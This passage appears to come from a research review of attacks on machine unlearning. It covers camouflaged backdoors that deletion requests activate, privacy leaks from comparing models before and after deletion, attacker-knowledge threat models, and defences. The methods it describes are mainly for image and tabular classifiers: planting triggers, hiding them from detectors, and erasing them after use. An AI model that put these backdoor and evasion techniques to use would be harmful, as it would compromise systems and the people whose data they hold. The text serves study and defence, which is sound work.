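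White-box attackers did better without poisoning because they could fit the trigger to the trained model, while the poisoning attacker had to choose it before training. Poisoning did better in the black-box tests, in which the attacker had contributed 40% of the data, could query the model for probabilities, and trained a substitute to imitate its outputs. The table gives the success rate without poisoning, then with it.

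| Substitute | Target: ResNet-18 | Target: VGG-16 | Target: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57.0% / 56.1% | 57.1% / 72.0% | 44.9% / 57.9% |
| VGG-16 | 34.9% / 54.1% | 64.8% / 77.3% | 50.7% / 58.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.3% / 49.1% | 60.5% / 71.3% | 64.0% / 65.0% |

Poisoning gave the better result in eight of the nine pairs. Using a substitute whose architecture didn't match the target's, rather than one that did, lowered the success rate by 4 to 35 percentage points without poisoning and by 2 to 7 points with it. This is probably because the target has learned the planted trigger, whereas a trigger designed on the substitute may exploit a weakness that the target lacks.

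The black-box attacker, without access to the target's parameters, was less successful than the white-box attacker even with a matching architecture. On ResNet-18 with 40% of the data and no poisoning, the white-box attacker succeeded in about 88% of attempts and the black-box attacker in 57.0%. Both knew the unlearning algorithm. When a white-box attacker assumed the wrong algorithm, the success rate was 68% to 78%, compared with 81% to 88% when the attacker assumed the right one.

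Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod's *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* also relies on a weak signal that deletion makes stronger, but spreads it over several classes. The attacker then requests the deletion of examples that contain no poison, so an owner who inspects the request won't find the trigger, as they might in a request to delete camouflage images. Such a deletion could strengthen the signal by raising its share of the training data. If 50 of 1,050 examples carry the signal, deleting 500 of the others raises its share from 4.8% to 9.1%.

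### What the attacker can know at each stage

Even a white-box attacker must choose the poisoned data before the final parameters exist, as with the planted examples that forced an owner to retrain more often. Camouflaging an attack on a single image depends heavily on predicting the result of training, but adding a patch to mislabeled images requires almost no prediction.

Knowledge of the trained model is useful to an attacker who still has choices to make after training. An attacker who has already prepared the camouflage only has to decide when to delete it. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, an anonymous conference submission, describes an attack that is designed to postpone as many choices as possible. The attacker sees nobody else's training data and plants several groups of examples without choosing a victim. Later, the attacker learns the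 model's parameters and picks the groups whose deletion would push the model towards the desired error.

The attacker tries to arrange the groups so that their effects on the parameters point in evenly spread directions. In a plane, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because combining two of them can produce any direction between them. In general, $n$ groups arranged this way cover $n-1$ dimensions. A deep network has millions of parameters, so five groups would cover only a tiny part of the possible changes, and the attack depends on that part containing errors useful to the attacker.

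Federated learning trains a model in stages, and participants normally receive the shared model during training, so an attacker among them could adjust later contributions to its current parameters. In *BadFU* (2025), a malicious participant trains on backdoor examples and on camouflage examples that hide the backdoor, then activates it through seemingly legitimate unlearning requests.

### Checks before and after deletion

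Camouflage protects the attacker mainly from checks on the original model. Neural Cleanse, a common check, searches for a small pattern that makes the model classify images of other classes as a given class, and treats an anomaly score below −2 as a sign of a backdoor. Huang, Mao and Zhong measured −4.82 for an unhidden backdoor on CIFAR-10, −2.76 with the camouflage of Zhang and colleagues, and −0.75 with their own. Filters that look for unusual training images also missed most of their poisoned images.

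The same check works much better after the deletion. Once the owner had retrained without the camouflage, the score for the patch trigger returned to −4.82. Fine-tuning the retrained model then reduced the attack's success from 100% to 10.1%. A more elaborate trigger called Narcissus escaped detection and still worked on 90.5% of images after fine-tuning. Huang, Mao and Zhong object that checking after every request takes too long, but an owner could process requests in batches and check once per batch.

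The owner can also screen deletion requests. Zhang and colleagues proposed rejecting requests to delete images if the model is unusually uncertain about them. With a threshold that accepted 90% of honest requests, this lowered the newer attack's success on CIFAR-10 after full retraining from 100% to 73.2%, and the older attack's to 42.3%. With SISA, the owner can instead compare the predictions of the separate models. On traffic signs with three shards, this lowered the attack's success from 100% to 1.7%, but on CIFAR-10 the attack still succeeded 92.1% of the time.

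Another option is to delete all of a contributor's data when they ask to delete some of it. This would remove the poison along with the camouflage, though an attacker could get around it by submitting the two from separate accounts.

An owner who discovers a backdoor cannot rely on retraining unless they find nearly all the poisoned examples. In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) tested cases where the owner had found only some of them. Retraining on the remaining data removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the undiscovered examples taught the new model the same trigger. A method that edits the trained model removed 93.72%. The attacker may also remove the evidence before the owner finds it. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues note that earlier attacks leave lasting traces in the model, and they design a backdoor that the attacker can remove through unlearning after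 using it.

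## Inferring private data from a model that has deleted something

The attackers described so far wanted to damage a model or, in the test on Iris, to copy it. Deletion can also help an attacker who wants private data, because the change in the model depends on what the owner removed. The first section's toy model, a single number fitted to 1, 2 and 6, had the value 3. Retraining it without the 6 gives 1.5. Anyone who sees both values and knows there were originally three data points can calculate $3\times 3-2\times 1.5=6$. Neither value alone would reveal the 6. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this attack, because it also gives the retrained value of 1.5.

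Classifiers can leak in the same way. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier can completely reveal a deleted example to an attacker who can only query the classifier before and after the deletion. In the six-point example, deleting the example at 8 moves the boundary from 6 to 7. The old boundary was halfway between the deleted example and the closest example of class A, so an attacker who knows that the class A example is at 4 can work out that the deleted one was at 8.

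### Comparing predictions before and after

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the example and wants to learn something about the person it is about. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ACM CCS 2021) gives the example of a patient's clinical records. If a hospital trained a model on people with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that the patient's records were in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

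An ordinary membership attack queries a single model. It relies on overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training examples than on new ones. If a model is about equally accurate on both, an attacker using this method can learn little from its predictions.

The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study has black-box access to the model before and after the deletion. They query both versions with the example and compare the two lists of class probabilities. To learn how a deletion affects these probabilities, the attacker first trains a substitute model on their own data, removes one example and retrains. They collect both versions' predictions for the removed example and, for comparison, for an example that neither version was trained on. After repeating this many times, they train a small classifier to tell the two cases apart and apply it to the real model's predictions.

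The main tests used 20 substitutes with 100 retrained versions of each, but five substitutes with a few versions each worked nearly as well. How the attacker combines the two lists of probabilities matters more. If the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the attacker can give the attack classifier all four numbers, the differences (0.2, −0.2), or the distance between the lists, about 0.28. Against a logistic regression model, one attack classifier scored 0.969 with the distance and 0.505 with the unsorted lists side by side. For heavily overfitted models, the lists side by side worked better because the probabilities themselves reveal membership.

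The table compares the attack with ordinary membership inference after the owner deleted one example and retrained the model. The scores are AUROC values (0.5 is chance) for telling deleted examples from unused ones. Adult contains census records, and Insta-NY is a tabular dataset of 19,215 records in nine classes.

| Dataset and model | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | Ordinary attack | Attack on both versions |
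|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.4 points | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST, small image network | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 38.3 points | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The ordinary attack did no better than chance on the decision tree and the logistic regression model, while the attack on both versions was right most of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack is relatively independent of overfitting, but neither attack worked on the two networks with a gap of less than half a point. This may be partly because a retrained neural network starts from new random weights, which can hide the effect of one missing example.

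The attacker needs to know very little about the target. When the substitutes were decision trees trained on Insta-NY and the target was a decision tree trained on similar data from another city, the attack's score fell only from 0.944 to 0.931. Against a ResNet-50 target, the attack even scored higher with DenseNet substitutes (0.847) than with ResNet-50 substitutes (0.719).

The attack is weaker when the owner deletes other people's examples at the same time. In a test on Insta-NY with logistic regression, its score fell from 0.972 when the owner deleted one of the 5,000 training examples to 0.842 when the owner deleted ten. SISA also lowered the scores, because the retrained model is only one of several whose predictions the owner averages.

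The owner can also limit what the service returns. On the same kind of model, returning only the highest probability lowered the score only slightly, from 0.969 to 0.948. Returning only the label lowered it to 0.546, since deleting one example rarely changes a label. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker can often recover much of the probability information from labels by sending many slightly different queries. Training with differential privacy lowered the score to 0.519, but this usually makes the model less accurate.

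### If the old model is no longer available

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, consider access to both versions of the model unrealistic. They argue that an owner takes the old model offline as soon as the unlearned one is ready, so an attacker can examine only the new one. They also mistakenly state that the 2021 attack needs the old model's parameters. It needs only predictions, which an attacker can save while the old model is still online.

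If the owner replaces the model, however, the attacker must already have the example and query the old model with it before the deletion. Someone who obtains a medical record afterwards is too late. The restriction is weaker where old versions are still available, for instance because the owner published the weights or participants in federated learning received them.

Zheng and colleagues study an attacker who has only the unlearned model and seeks less detailed information, namely which class or classes the owner removed entirely. They test three levels of access.

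An attacker who has the model's parameters and a small sample of training data keeps the inner layers and trains new final layers on small datasets, some from the retained classes and others from unrelated data. A final layer trained on retained data should be more similar to the model's own final layer, so the attacker compares each new layer's weights with the model's, using dot products or differences. The mathematical argument for this assumes, among other things, that the features of different classes are at right angles, which is only roughly true of real networks.

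For each class, an attacker with the model's parameters but no data starts from random noise and uses gradients to turn it into an input that the model assigns to that class with high confidence. The results look like noise to a person, but the model usually classifies them with high confidence unless it has unlearned the class. An attacker who sees only outputs searches for such inputs with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly changes the most successful candidates in each round.

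The table gives, for each level, the best average success rate across five unlearning methods and four datasets with ten classes each. The success rate is the share of classes that the attacker correctly identifies as removed or retained. The last two rows are calculations for comparison.

| Attacker's access or strategy | One class removed | Three classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and some training data | 91.6% | 96.1% |
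| Parameters only | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Outputs only | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Say that no class was removed | 90% | 70% |
| Name the right number of classes at random | 82% | 58% |

Zheng and colleagues compare their results with 50%, the score from a coin toss for each class. This standard is too low, because most classes are retained. When one class was missing, the attacker who saw only outputs did worse than someone who named a class at random. With three missing classes, the same method beat both simple strategies. Attackers who saw the parameters did much better, especially the one who scored 98.5% without any training data. That attacker outperformed the one with data, which must be due to the method, because an attacker can always ignore data. On SVHN, the method without data failed once the owner had removed more than four classes, but comparing final layers still worked.

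Zheng and colleagues also mention a simpler attack, in which an attacker with a few labelled images of each class could find the deleted class by looking at the model's errors. After retraining without one CIFAR-10 class, their model recognised 0.08% of the images in that class and 77.6% of the others. They consider this attack unrealistic because training data is usually secret, but public photographs of ships and cats would probably be enough. The more complicated attacks are more useful when suitable inputs are hard to find, for example if each class is a private person's face.

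### Leaks about the examples that remain

A deletion might also expose people who did not ask for one. Chen and colleagues tested this on Insta-NY by deleting a single example and trying to identify the remaining training examples. The attack did better than ordinary membership inference, but its AUROC stayed below 0.6.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, report much larger leaks. Their attacker again has black-box access to both versions of the model and trains substitutes, but classifies each example as deleted, retained or never used. The attacker cannot influence which examples the owner deletes and does not know the architecture or the unlearning method.

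For each example, the attacker uses only the probability that the model gives to the correct class before and after the deletion. A retained example might have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, a deleted one 0.99 and 0.60, and an unused one 0.61 and 0.60. The deleted example has a much larger difference between its two probabilities than the others. The retained and unused examples have the same difference but different sums. Fu and colleagues trained a small neural network on either the two probabilities or their sum and difference, and both choices worked about equally well.

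The F1-score measures the attack's success by combining the share of a group's examples that the attack finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. With three groups of equal size, random guessing would score about 33%. The table gives the overall scores for a ResNet-18 that the owner retrained from scratch. CINIC-10 and TinyImageNet are image datasets with 10 and 200 classes.

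| Dataset | Fu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues' method, adapted to three groups | Two separate membership attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | 62.1% | 57.0% |
| CINIC-10 | 59.3% | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 92.5% | 86.4% | 83.3% |

Using the wrong architecture for the substitute model lowered the score by at most about four percentage points, the wrong dataset by less than two, and the wrong unlearning method by less than eight.

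To test whether deletion exposes retained examples, Fu and colleagues compared this attack with an ordinary one on each version of the model. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary attack identified 82.0% of retained examples as training data before the deletion and 92.7% after retraining, while the attack using both versions identified 95.7%. They claim a gain of up to 22.7 points over the best attack on a single version, but that figure is relative to the ordinary attack on the original model. Relative to the ordinary attack on the version where it does better, the largest gain in their results is 12.5 points.

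These percentages also leave out false alarms. An attack that classified every example as training data would recognise 100% of the retained ones. The F1-score accounts for false alarms, and it was 80.8% for retained examples in the same CIFAR-100 test.

It is also unclear how much of the increase after retraining comes from the deletion. Fu and colleagues suggest that, without the deleted examples, training fits the remaining ones more closely. But a model retrained on nearly the same data should behave much like the original. If the new model were more overfitted for another reason, such as longer training, the ordinary attack would also improve. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the overall score was 53.4% when both versions were heavily overfitted, but only 37.5%, slightly better than guessing, when neither was. Less overfitting may also explain why Chen and colleagues found so little leakage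 about retained examples in their simpler models.

Reducing overfitting is therefore a natural defence. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, lowered the attack's score on a small CIFAR-10 network from 62.9% to 43.9%. It also lowered the network's test accuracy from 68.0% to 63.2%. Differential privacy with $\epsilon=2$ made the attack no better than guessing, but test accuracy fell to 47.0%.

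### Deleting one's own data to learn about other people's

The attackers in these tests observe deletions that somebody else requested. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies an attacker who contributes data and then requests its deletion in order to learn about other people.

Their simplest example is a median. Suppose five people contribute the values 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, and the owner publishes the median, 7. The attacker, who contributed the 12, asks the owner to delete it. Four values remain, so the owner publishes the lower of the two middle ones, 5, as the new median. The attacker has learned another person's value, although that person did not request a deletion and the owner calculated the new median correctly.

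A median reveals somebody's value even without deletions, so Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about a task that an owner can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. If the owner repeats the task from scratch after every deletion, an attacker who controls just a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The number of records needed is $\omega(1)$, meaning that it must grow with the size of the dataset but can grow arbitrarily slowly.

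The task is to publish approximate answers to counting questions, such as how many records have a certain property. The questions come in batches, and the number of marker records in the dataset determines which batch the dataset's owner answers. One batch reveals little about anyone. But the markers belong to the attacker, who deletes them one at a time to make the owner answer every batch in turn. Earlier research had shown that approximate answers to enough such questions determine nearly all the records if the errors are small compared with the square root of the number of records.

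With $b$ batches and a marker count accurate to within $k$, the attacker needs $3kb$ markers. For 20 batches and a count accurate to within 5, that is 300 markers, which could expose a dataset of far more than 300 people.

Cohen and colleagues designed the task for this proof, and it is nothing like training a classifier. The theorem shows that matching a retrained model does not in general protect the people whose data remains, but it does not show that ordinary classifiers leak this much. The attacker also needs to see the output after each of many deletions, while Chen and colleagues assume access to only two versions.

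They propose a definition of security that covers the remaining data. Let $A(D)$ be the first output and $A(D,y_1,\dots,y_i)$ the output after the deletion of $y_1$ to $y_i$. An algorithm is $k$-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator, a procedure without access to the dataset, such that for any sequence of $k'\le k$ deletions

$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(A(D),y_1,\dots,y_{k'}\big)\approx\big(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_{k'})\big).$$

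The sign in the middle means the two sides have nearly the same distribution. If someone could produce all the later outputs from the first output and the deleted values, the later outputs reveal nothing new about anyone else. A published sum meets the definition because the new sum is the old one minus the deleted value. The median does not, since nobody could calculate the 5 from the 7 and the 12. Stricter versions of the definition let the attacker choose each deletion after seeing the previous output, or choose whose records to take over as the deletions proceed.

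The definition deliberately does not protect the person who deletes their data. Anyone who sees a sum before and after a deletion can calculate the deleted value, and Cohen and colleagues regard this as a risk that people may choose to take. The definition also doesn't guarantee unlearning, because an owner who published one result and ignored every deletion request would satisfy it. An owner would therefore have to combine it with a separate requirement to remove the data.

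### Parameters or a second version

None of these studies varies both kinds of access on the same model. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, come closest, with an attacker who has the parameters of a linear regression model before and after a deletion. Let $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ be these parameters, and $x$ the features of the deleted record. Then

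$$C\,(\beta^+-\beta^-)=\alpha\,x,$$

where the matrix $C$ summarises how the features vary together in the training data, and $\alpha$ is a single unknown number. The attacker multiplies the change in the parameters by $C$ to get the deleted record up to a scaling factor. Linear models usually include a constant feature equal to 1, which fixes the scale.

Suppose the owner fits a line to the points (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 8) and gets $y=-1+2x$. After the owner deletes the last point and refits, the line is $y=x$. Subtracting the new parameters from the old ones gives (−1, 1). Multiplying $C$, which has the rows (4, 8) and (8, 24), by this difference gives (4, 16). Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 4), where 1 is the constant and 4 is the deleted point's $x$-value.

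A real attacker does not know $C$, but Bertran and colleagues estimated it using data from other people in the same population. On census data from three US states, they reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly from fully retrained models. An advanced membership attack on a single model of this kind did little better than guessing whether a record was in the training data.

For other models, the attacker can run the second-order update backwards, using the change in the parameters to estimate the deleted example's gradient and then the example itself. Reconstructed CIFAR-10 images clearly resembled the deleted ones. However, the models were simple, with at most about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Bertran and colleagues did not test a deep network in which every layer changes.

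An attacker who wants to learn about a deleted example gains more from seeing the model both before and after the deletion than from knowing its parameters. Chen and colleagues' attack improved from chance to 0.983 on logistic regression when it added a second set of predictions, without using any parameters. Once an attacker has both versions, knowing the parameters can let them recover the contents of a record they have never seen, rather than only a yes-or-no answer about a record they already hold.

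Access to the parameters helps an attacker more when the owner removes a whole class, because the gap this leaves is visible in the unlearned model alone. If the model is overfitted, the attacker can learn most of what can be learned about retained examples from a single version. But keeping the weights secret does little to protect people who request deletion if the service still returns exact probabilities before and after each deletion. Processing requests in batches and returning less detailed predictions would protect them more.

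## Why attack studies assume full knowledge of the model

Most studies of attacks that damage a model through deletion assume the attacker knows the model's parameters, although few real attackers would. Marchant and colleagues make this assumption to evaluate the worst case, but concede that it may be too pessimistic. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical and says researchers analyse white-box attacks mainly to test systems against worst-case attackers and to evaluate defences.

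NIST's definitions are stricter than those in many deletion studies. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may be able to query the model, but knows nothing else about how the owner trained it. Any attacker in between is grey-box, including one who knows the parameters but not the training data. Several attackers from earlier sections would change category under these definitions.

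| Attacker | Label in the study | Label under NIST's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: complete information | White-box | White-box |
| Huang and colleagues: parameters, unlearning algorithm, some training data | White-box | Grey-box |
| Zhao and colleagues: substitute model, real training examples | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Huang and colleagues: loss after trial deletions, unlearning algorithm, some training data | Black-box | Grey-box |
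| Hu and colleagues: predictions, own contributed examples | Black-box | Closest to black-box |

### The case for a fully informed attacker

One argument comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only a key secret. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to rely on a secret defence algorithm, even against a black-box attacker.

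For deletion, this means assuming that the attacker knows the unlearning procedure, but not necessarily the weights, which an owner might treat as the key. Carlini and colleagues argue that a good secret should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system. Weights do poorly on both. Replacing them requires retraining, and the new model may be similar enough for old attacks to work. An attacker can also train a copy from the model's predictions, and deletions may make this easier.

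The random noise $b$ in the method that Marchant and colleagues attacked is a better secret, because the owner draws new noise at every retraining. Someone with the final weights and all the training data could still calculate it, because the gradient of the training objective without the noise term equals $-b$ at the objective's minimum.

A separate argument is that a fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one can. Let $S_B$ be the set of attacks available to a black-box attacker, $S_W$ the set available to a white-box attacker, and $h(s)$ the harm that attack $s$ causes. If $S_W$ contains all of $S_B$, then

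$$\max_{s\in S_W} h(s)\;\ge\;\max_{s\in S_B} h(s).$$

An attacker who has the weights can still run any black-box attack, either by ignoring the weights or by using them to answer their own queries. A model that withstands the best white-box attack therefore also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow.

The inequality requires the two attackers to be equal in every other respect, and they may not be. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows how the owner trained the model but not the finished model. The paper points out that a white-box attacker may know less than this one about some things, such as the distribution of the training data. It considers this unimportant for attacks that alter test inputs, where knowing the finished model is always more useful. The difference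 matters more for deletion, because full knowledge of the model doesn't help an attacker who lacks the right training examples to delete, such as the 8 in the six-point example.

Worst-case analysis is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one. Testing unlearning on random forget sets can miss rare failures in the same way. If a thorough search with full knowledge of the model finds no harmful deletion request, honest users are unlikely to send one by accident.

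Secrecy may also be temporary. An employee may leak the weights or the owner may publish them, and the owner cannot take them back once others have downloaded them. An owner who relied on secrecy would then have to fix the deletion procedure when attackers could already be exploiting it.

The last argument is that a fixed, strong attacker makes studies comparable. If two defences face attackers with the same full knowledge, differences in the results should come mainly from the defences. Black-box results also depend on the substitute model and the number of queries. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box testing as the most common approach in robustness research and attributes its spread to researchers publishing their defences and models.

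Two attacks that are both called white-box may not be comparable. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper whose white-box attacker has the training data and another whose white-box attacker does not. Deletion studies differ in the same way, so comparing them fairly requires listing what each attacker knows and can do.

### How researchers came to expect adaptive attacks

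The current practice of assuming full knowledge developed in research on adversarial examples. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested some defences against an attacker who did not know that the model had a defence, to show that these defences failed even against such a weak attacker. Others then used this attacker as a standard, and the developers of a defence called HGD claimed white-box security on that basis.

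In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) rejected this use of the term. They pointed out that even a black-box attacker may know which defence the owner uses and lack only its exact parameters. Carlini and Wagner later said they regretted not making their purpose clear.

Knowing how a defence works can make an attack far more effective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, which made harmful inputs harder to find but did not remove them. Attacks designed for these seven defeated six completely and one partially.

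If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying an image, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot start. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when calculating the prediction but leave it out when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but accurate enough to guide the search. Against attacks of this kind, the four CIFAR-10 defences that relied on useless gradients kept at most 9% accuracy, while adversarial training, which does not rely on them, kept 47%.

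Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence, and not just with existing attacks at their default settings. The same applies to deletion. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the LPIPS image check stopped working well once the attacker limited the size of the alterations.

### Measured attacks and the worst case

The inequality above compares the best possible attacks, but researchers can only measure the attacks they find. If a search algorithm finds the attack $\hat s$, its harm is a lower bound on the worst case:

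$$h(\hat s)\;\le\;\max_{s\in S_W} h(s).$$

Carlini and colleagues note that calculating the maximum exactly is usually infeasible. Marchant and colleagues likewise say that their gradient method finds only local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve but that may not be the best overall.

In experiments, a black-box attack can do better than a white-box one, as it did in Huang and colleagues' test with ten ImageNet images. A grey-box attacker also beat a white-box one by a tiny margin in Marchant and colleagues' comparison on Binary-MNIST. Athalye and colleagues treat such a result as a warning that the white-box search may have failed, and they say the same of attacks that do not improve when the attacker may make larger changes to the input.

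The slow-down attack shows that an attack's measured effect need not be the worst case. When Marchant and colleagues let the attacker change each image by up to half of the possible total, the owner retrained after an average of 3.42 deletions. With no effective limit, the average was 3.54, so the attack was slightly weaker, though the difference may be due to chance. The best possible attack cannot become weaker when the limit rises, because the attacker can still submit the earlier images.

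A successful white-box attack proves that the harm is possible, but an attack can fail simply because the search was poor. For instance, SISA was the hardest method to attack in Zhao and colleagues' tests of chosen deletions. This may be partly because it is difficult to optimise through retraining, and a better search might succeed more often. Only a mathematical proof can put an upper limit on the harm, and the proofs for deletion mostly cover simple models.

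For the same reason, the gap between a white-box and a black-box result depends partly on how well the researchers optimised each attack, so it does not exactly measure the value of knowing the parameters.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics and rarely need the methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

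Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's phishing detector, which was uncertain about 9,000 or so phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the others used tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to fool another phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solutions last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

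*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers of network intrusion detection systems have no access to the model's gradients, and that most defences against gradient attacks therefore have large drawbacks and little benefit.

One reply is that an attacker may get a similar result without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that this attacker would try random changes and keep the best one, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack but searches less efficiently. Huang and colleagues' black-box attack shows that random trials can work for deletion too, but it needs a large number of trial deletions, at least 2,000.

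Some deletion attacks are also simple. An attacker can request the deletion of the images the model classifies with the least confidence, or of randomly chosen records from a minority group. The finding that real attackers prefer simple methods is therefore no reason to ignore deletion attacks.

### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed figures on access, from a survey of 271 people working with AI in companies. The table shows the share of respondents who said outsiders had each kind of access. Evasion means altering an input to change the prediction.

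| Access for outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No access to the model itself | 75.5% |
| Model publicly available | 7.7% |
| Training data publicly accessible | 6.6% |
| Enough access for white-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Enough access for black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| At least 1,000 queries | about 24% |

Blending 400 images would take 400 queries, which the systems in the last row would allow. Pushing 400 images would take about 83 million queries at the ZOO method's rate, so it would be practical only where queries are unlimited, which 15.6% of respondents reported.

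An attacker can have some information about a model's parameters even when the weights are secret. Of the survey respondents, 48.1% started from a third party's model and trained it further on their own data. If the starting model is public, an attacker who identifies it has a good basis for a substitute model, although the survey does not show how many of the starting models were public.

Grosse and colleagues also find that poisoning research assumes attackers control too much of the training data. Of the 16 papers they considered, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three allowed more. The camouflaged backdoors in the earlier section needed only 1.5% to 3%, which is more realistic. Attackers who contributed 10% to 50% of the training data, as in Liu and colleagues' work, are less common in practice.

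The survey did not ask about deletion. Unlike an ordinary outsider, a person who requests deletion has normally contributed training data, even if the dataset as a whole is closed to the public. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, so the percentages are rough estimates.

### Deletion in deployed systems

There is much less evidence about unlearning in deployed systems. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* claims that existing approximate methods require too much computation for real security systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, but it does so to argue for its own faster method and does not survey what companies use. The order against Ever shows that regulators can make a company delete whole models, but not how often companies unlearn single examples.

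None of the attack studies discussed here documents a malicious deletion request sent to a working service. Their results come from experiments, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. Apruzzese and colleagues' search of the incident database does not show this either, because it concerned adversarial examples and dates from early 2023 at the latest.

Real attacks through deletion would also be hard to recognise, because a malicious request to delete genuine examples looks the same as a legitimate one. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly concede that some real attackers may use gradients, though nobody can prove it yet.

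### Likely harm and the choice of defence

White-box results can mislead an owner who treats them as a forecast, because the more powerful attack is not necessarily the greater danger. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds in 90% of attempts but is possible against only 4.1% of systems, while a black-box attack succeeds in 40% and is possible against 34.6%. If someone tried each attack once on every system, the white-box attack would succeed against about 3.7% of them and the black-box attack against about 13.8%. This is only an illustration, since the access figures are the survey's estimates for evasion.

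The attacker's assumed knowledge can also affect the choice of defence. Returning only labels withholds the probabilities that Pushing needs, but does nothing against an attacker who has the weights. This defence would therefore appear useless in a study that tested only white-box attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because such attackers are more common. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* likewise considers partial protection worthwhile until researchers find a defence that withstands white-box attacks.

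Athalye and Carlini reply that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attackers tend to fail against black-box ones too. For example, an attacker facing the service that returns only labels can recover some of the missing information by sending many slightly different queries. A restriction that is easy to add is still worth having if it makes attacks harder, but the owner should not rely on it alone.

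Some defences work regardless of what the attacker knows about the model. For instance, if the operator unlearns its stored copy of an example instead of the copy submitted in the deletion request, altering the submitted copy has no effect, even if the attacker knows every weight.

### A protection method for three kinds of attacker

Jasiorski and colleagues distinguish three attackers by what they know about the system. The system-agnostic attacker has no access to it. The output-aware attacker can see how the model classifies chosen examples. The parameter-aware attacker knows the weights before and after unlearning, as an administrator might. The researchers separately describe the attacker's knowledge of the training data, the number of examples the attacker can delete, and the share of the data the attacker can choose from. All the attackers want to reduce the model's accuracy as much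 as possible within these limits.

Jasiorski and colleagues' protection method, healing, replaces each deleted example with the closest spare from a reserve, but only if the distance between them is below a threshold $\delta$. In a version called the twins strategy, the owner finds a similar spare for each training example in advance. This takes a lot of extra data, so they suggest using it for the most important examples or those that people are most likely to delete.

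The paper does not report results separately for the three attackers, but two of its MNIST tests roughly match the first two attackers. The table gives accuracy after the Hessian-based update and after healing with five more passes through the data.

| Attacker | Closest test | After deletion | After healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-agnostic | 25 images of the digit 7 | 90.2% | 99.0% |
| Output-aware | 25 images with the worst scores | 11.7% | 87.7% with similar spares, 92.7% with random ones |
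| Parameter-aware | None | Not tested | Not tested |

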